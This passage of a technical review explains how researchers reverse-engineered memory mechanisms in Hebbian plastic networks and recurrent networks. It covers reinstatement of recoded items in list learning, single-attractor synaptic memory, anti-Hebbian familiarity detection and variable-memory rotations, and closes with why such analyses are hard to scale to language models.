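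An obvious test for this kind of reinstatement is to compare the activity with the pattern that each item originally produced. Miconi and Kay found those patterns only at step 1. If they had stopped there, they would have concluded that the network reinstated nothing.

The separate coefficients on the connections also suggested that a network might need to write an item using a pattern different from its original one. Suppose two units send to a third, with plasticity coefficients of 1 and −1, and an item's original pattern on the two sending units is (1, 1). To make the item excite the third unit in future, the network has to write while the third unit is active. If the sending units show the original pattern during the write, the item's later effect is 1 × 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 × 1 = 0, so the write achieves nothing. If they show (1, −1), which is at right angles to the original pattern, the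 effect is 1 × 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) × 1 = 2.

Miconi and Kay therefore used optimisation to calculate, for each item, the recoded pattern that would make a Hebbian update move the item in the right direction. The recoded patterns' correlations with the originals were always below 0.1 in size. When they searched the activity again, they found the recoded patterns of D and E at step 2, with opposite signs. They also found those of C and F, with the signs needed to move these items the right way, and weaker traces of B and G. At step 3, the activity contained a recoded version of the decision axis, with a sign that matched the network's choice.

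These pieces explain the update at step 4. Here c̃ is the recoded pattern of C, and likewise for the other items. When D is the first item, the activity at step 2 contains c̃ + d̃ − ẽ − f̃. The network has wrongly chosen E, so the decision axis appears at step 3 with a negative sign. The signal m is also negative after an error. The two negatives cancel, so the update links C and D to the upper end of the axis and E and F to the lower end.

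The reinstated patterns show that activity at step 2 did contain information about individual items, even though the decoders could not reliably detect the items' ranks. Decoding probably failed because the decoders pooled episodes and so could detect only patterns that episodes share. Every episode uses new random items, so the pattern for the fourth item in one episode has nothing in common with the pattern for the fourth item in the next.

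### Is the reinstatement real?

Miconi and Kay looked for patterns that they had designed to make the update work, and such a search could find a weak match by accident. The correlations they plot for all pairs run only from about −0.3 to 0.3. But the patterns appeared at the one step where the update required them, for the right items and with the right signs, which makes the result more convincing.

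The earlier version of the work adds two comparisons between episodes. In the first, Miconi and Kay selected episodes in which the network had seen neither D with E nor C with D before trial 20. In these, C didn't move when D and E appeared, though F still did. Likewise, F didn't move if the network had never seen it with E. In the second comparison, D and E appeared in the very first trial. The activity at step 2 then contained the recoded patterns of D and E but not those of their neighbours. The slow weights therefore produce the recoded patterns of the items shown, while the network has to learn during the episode which other items to bring back.

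Across the 2,000 episodes, items with stronger reinstatement at step 2 also moved further at step 4. An even more direct test would subtract c̃ from the activity at step 2, leave everything else unchanged, and check that C stays in place. Deletion and replacement tests on language models work this way.

### How one item comes to retrieve another

The network learns which items to bring back from the write at step 3. When C and D appear together in an early trial, the activity at step 1 is c − d, where c and d are the original patterns. The activity at step 2 includes c̃ − d̃. A Hebbian update would add the product of the two:

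(c̃ − d̃)(c − d)ᵀ = c̃cᵀ + d̃dᵀ − d̃cᵀ − c̃dᵀ

The last term has the wrong sign. If it stayed that way, D would bring back −c̃ the next time it appeared, and a later update would push C and D in opposite directions. But the trained network makes m negative at step 3, whether or not its choice was right. This reverses every sign in the product, so D brings back c̃.

This sketch leaves out the separate coefficients, but it explains why the signal does not depend on reward at the moment the reward arrives, even though the network learns from rewards. The write at step 3 records which items belong together, and the write at step 4 records their order.

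In the terms used for other memories, each item's original pattern is a key and its neighbour's recoded pattern is a value. The pass through the plastic weights at step 2 is a memory read. One part of the result lies along the decision axis and determines the choice. Another part reinstates the neighbours and has no effect until the network writes two steps later.

### Networks that infer order but cannot link lists

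In the two less accurate runs, by contrast, m depends strongly on reward at step 3, so the write links the items at step 1 directly to the response at step 2. Miconi and Kay call this solution passive because it changes only the items in the current trial. The passive networks could infer the order of a single list reasonably well, but they failed to link two lists.

A made-up set of scores shows why. The scores in each list run from 3 to −3 before the linking trials. The passive update changes only the scores of D and E, while the active update also changes those of their neighbours, with smaller changes for items further away.

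| Item | Before linking | Passive update | Active update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| D | −3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| F | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| G | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| H | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Both updates put D above E. But the passive update leaves C below D, E and F, so the network learns the linking pair and loses an order it had already learned. The active update orders all eight items correctly. The real network, however, made many errors on C and D after linking, as monkeys do.

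Two passive networks are a small sample, and they also differ from the active ones in ways other than reinstatement. But Miconi and Kay report that nearly all networks learned one of these two solutions across several experimental settings, and the mechanism explains why the passive solution fails.

### What a map of past states would leave out

An observer can break down the choice at step 2 into contributions from past writes. But each past state can have a different weight for every unit, as in other networks with separate plasticity coefficients, so after 20 trials with two writes each, a full map for 200 units would contain 8,000 weights.

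Even this map would be misleading about how the network chooses between C and F just after the linking trial. It would show a large contribution from the write at step 4 of that trial. The network had retrieved C's own recoded pattern and stored it in that write. But an observer who looked up the trial's input would find D and E there, and might wrongly conclude that the network had treated C as similar to D.

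The map would also show little contribution from the write that made the retrieval possible. When C and D appeared together, the write at step 3 linked them but moved neither far along the decision axis, so its direct contribution to the later choice may be close to zero. Yet the comparison between episodes indicates that C would not have moved without that write. Tracing this influence requires following the read at step 2 of the linking trial into the write at step 4, and from there to the later choice.

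A simpler map, which measured the similarity between C's original pattern and the states stored in the linking trial, would not show C at all, because the two are almost unrelated unless the calculation includes the plasticity coefficients.

### Linking lists at the moment of choice

A different network can link lists in another way. In *AutoHebb*, Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026) removed the recurrent connections and moved the control signal into a separate small network. They trained simpler and simpler versions to find the smallest that could still do each task. Kay co-wrote both studies, so this is not a fully independent check on the earlier one.

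For a single list, one layer of fixed and plastic weights was enough. This layer gives each item a score and subtracts one score from the other. After an error, it changes both scores by an amount proportional to the difference. Suppose the first item has a score of 0.2 and the second 0.5, but the first should rank higher. The difference is −0.3. With a rate of 0.7, the first score rises by 0.21 to 0.41 and the second falls by 0.21 to 0.29, which puts the items in the right order. As in the passive networks, no other item's score changes. The same subtraction appeared in the weights of the larger trained networks.

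Linking two lists required a hidden layer with plastic weights before and after it. The weights before it link each item to the items that have appeared with it, and the weights after it link hidden patterns to the outcomes of past trials. When item C appears after the linking trials, its hidden pattern partly reproduces item D's, so C's score includes what the network has since learned about D.

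Levine and colleagues prove that this network can link two lists after one trial, under idealised conditions. One condition, which follows from the learning rates they allow, is that the hidden patterns of the two linking items must be far enough apart compared with those of neighbours within a list. For two lists of four items, with equal steps in score and equal distances between neighbours, the linking items' patterns must be more than three times as far apart as those of neighbours. Otherwise, an update large enough to reverse the linking pair could also disturb the order within a list.

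In the recurrent network, retrieval happens during learning and changes what the memory holds about C. In the smallest feedforward network, retrieval happens during the choice, and C's score depends on what the memory holds about other items. Both networks link the lists, so their choices alone don't show which method they use. After the linking trials, deleting what the memory has stored about D could tell them apart, because C should keep its new rank in the recurrent network but lose it in the feedforward one.

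The explanation of the second network has weaker support. Levine and colleagues replaced parts of the trained network with simpler ones, such as a control signal that is zero after a correct choice and a fixed negative number after an error. They did not reverse-engineer the version with two control signals, which scored highest on linking at 97.6 percent. They couldn't get linking from networks with only one set of plastic weights, but they haven't proved it impossible. The recurrent network can link with a single plastic matrix, which it uses for different purposes at different steps.

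The comparisons also show that Hebbian networks can score above chance on the linking test without a self-generated signal. Two kinds of network that lacked one, trained only on single lists, averaged 78.7 and 83.8 percent, where guessing gives 50 percent. How they do this remains unexplained.

### Memory without lasting activity

Both of these studies explain what the stored content means. A different kind of analysis follows how the memory changes over time. Aitken and Mihalas (2023), in *Neural population dynamics of computing with synaptic modulations*, built the multi-plasticity network, which has no recurrent connections and so can carry information forward only in its changing weights. Its hidden activity and its memory M follow

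h(t) = tanh(Wx(t) + (M(t−1) ⊙ W)x(t))

M(t) = λM(t−1) + ηh(t)x(t)ᵀ

The fixed weights W here also act as plasticity coefficients, because each entry of M multiplies the corresponding entry of W. So a connection whose fixed weight is zero cannot pass on stored content.

In the main task, the network received a series of inputs, each a sign for "red", a sign for "blue" or neither. When signalled to answer, it had to name the colour with more signs. Ordinary recurrent networks solve this task with a line attractor, a line of stable activity states. Each red sign moves the activity a little one way along the line and each blue sign the other way, so its position records the balance of evidence.

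Aitken and Mihalas found that their network's memory instead had a single attractor, close to a point, which was the same for every task. The memory always drifted back towards this attractor, but slowly enough for the network to produce its answer before the memory got there.

The equations suggest why a memory that fades to one point can still hold an answer. Without input, every entry of M shrinks at each step by the same factor λ, which Aitken and Mihalas usually capped at 0.95. With that cap, at most 36 percent of the stored content remains after 20 steps without input. But the traces of red and blue shrink together, so their relative sizes stay the same. The final signal then acts as a query, and the read adds up the traces of all the earlier signs.

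During such a delay, the hidden activity is a poor place to look for the memory. If the input is zero, both terms in the first equation are zero, whatever M contains. A probe on the activity would find only the response to noise, although the network could still answer correctly. An observer would have to examine M or send in a test input and record the response. Failing to decode a memory from activity is therefore even weaker evidence of its absence in a plastic network than in an ordinary recurrent one.

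The multi-plasticity network matched or exceeded recurrent networks on several measures in these counting tasks, and it also learned 19 other tasks from neuroscience. Changing weights are therefore enough for many tasks that researchers usually study with recurrent networks. The attractor describes how the whole memory changes, but it doesn't show which past inputs a particular read draws on.

### Recognising a repeat

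Familiarity detection requires even less from a read, because the network only has to report whether each pattern in a stream has appeared before, not return any content. In *Meta-learning synaptic plasticity and memory addressing for continual familiarity detection*, Tyulmankov, Yang and Abbott (2022) trained a plastic feedforward network to do this over long intervals.

Training favoured an anti-Hebbian rule, which weakens connections between active units. For example, say a pattern of 100 inputs, each 1 or −1, activates a unit, and the network stores the pattern by subtracting 0.01 times the pattern from the unit's incoming connections. If the pattern returns, the unit's input will be lower by 0.01 × 100 = 1. A weaker response, rather than a stronger one, therefore means that the pattern is familiar. Neurons in the brain also often respond less to a repeated image.

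The network also learned where to store each pattern. Its fixed weights selected a single hidden unit for each input, and that unit served as an index to the connections the network wrote or read. This resembles the slot layout with one hidden unit per item, except that the selection comes from the input rather than a separate signal. Reads are easier to trace than in the list-learning network because the active unit shows which connections the read uses. Several inputs may still select the same unit, so the index narrows down the source but doesn't always identify it.

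### Variables held in fixed weights

A related method works on networks whose connections don't change while they run. Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023), in *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained ordinary recurrent networks to take in a series of vectors and then produce new ones by a fixed linear rule. In the simplest task, the network had to keep repeating the series.

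They proposed that the hidden state contains a group of dimensions, called a variable memory, for each recent input. At every step, the contents of each group move to the next one. The last group receives the result of the rule, and the output weights read from it. For the repetition task, the rule copies the oldest item.

This structure isn't directly visible in a trained weight matrix, because each group of dimensions is spread over many units. Any square matrix can be rewritten in terms of a chosen set of stored patterns and their interactions, so such a description is not by itself evidence of the structure. Karuvally and colleagues therefore compared eigenvalues, which don't depend on the choice of patterns and describe how a matrix stretches and rotates certain directions. A belt with eight groups that returns to its start after eight steps should rotate these directions by multiples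 of 45 degrees.

They tested four tasks with two network sizes and three strengths of a penalty on large weights, using 20 random starting points. In 12 of the 24 combinations, the trained matrix had the predicted rank, and the rotations matched the prediction with an average error of at most 0.0112. These networks were all at least 94 percent accurate. One network was 97 percent accurate but did not match the prediction. Its task needed all 64 of the network's dimensions, and it seems to have stored the inputs in a more compressed way.

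When the method works, the hidden state shows each input moving from group to group. But small errors in calculating the groups can hide this pattern even when the rotations match. The analysis also treats the network as approximately linear, and Karuvally and colleagues note that networks with little spare capacity may store information nonlinearly.

In this form of memory, the network finds an item by how many steps ago it arrived, so changing the item's content would not change which group the network reads. Despite its name, the memory therefore doesn't use content-based addressing.

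### Why these analyses stay small

All of these studies use tasks in which the researchers know what the network has to remember. The researchers simplify the network until they can write its behaviour as a short procedure, then compare that procedure with the network or run it on its own. Miconi and Kay built a version of their procedure without neurons, and it produced suitable rankings. This shows that the procedure is sufficient for the task, and the comparisons between episodes are evidence that the trained network uses it.

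The simplifications may affect the result. The four-step trial is the shortest that allowed successful training, and the reset forced the network to keep its memory in its weights. A network with more time and no reset might also keep memory in its activity. Miconi and Kay saw signs of this in the networks they didn't reset.

Larger networks such as language models are harder to interpret mainly because they lack the features that made the list-learning network readable, not because they have more connections. The list-learning network has 40,000 plastic connections, and each recurrent layer in Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models holds only about three times as many numbers, though a language model has many such layers. Its text has no short list of items to test one by one, a word on its own may not produce the same key as it does in a sentence, and no single decision axis covers all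 its outputs. Most importantly, the search for recoded items required knowing precisely what each update should achieve, and nobody knows this for most of the writes in a language model.

Recoding of the kind found in the list-learning network may be a less serious complication in linear attention, which has no separate plasticity coefficients and so would not need it within a layer. Retrieved items could still re-enter the memory, because a layer computes its keys and values from activity that may already include the results of reads by lower layers.
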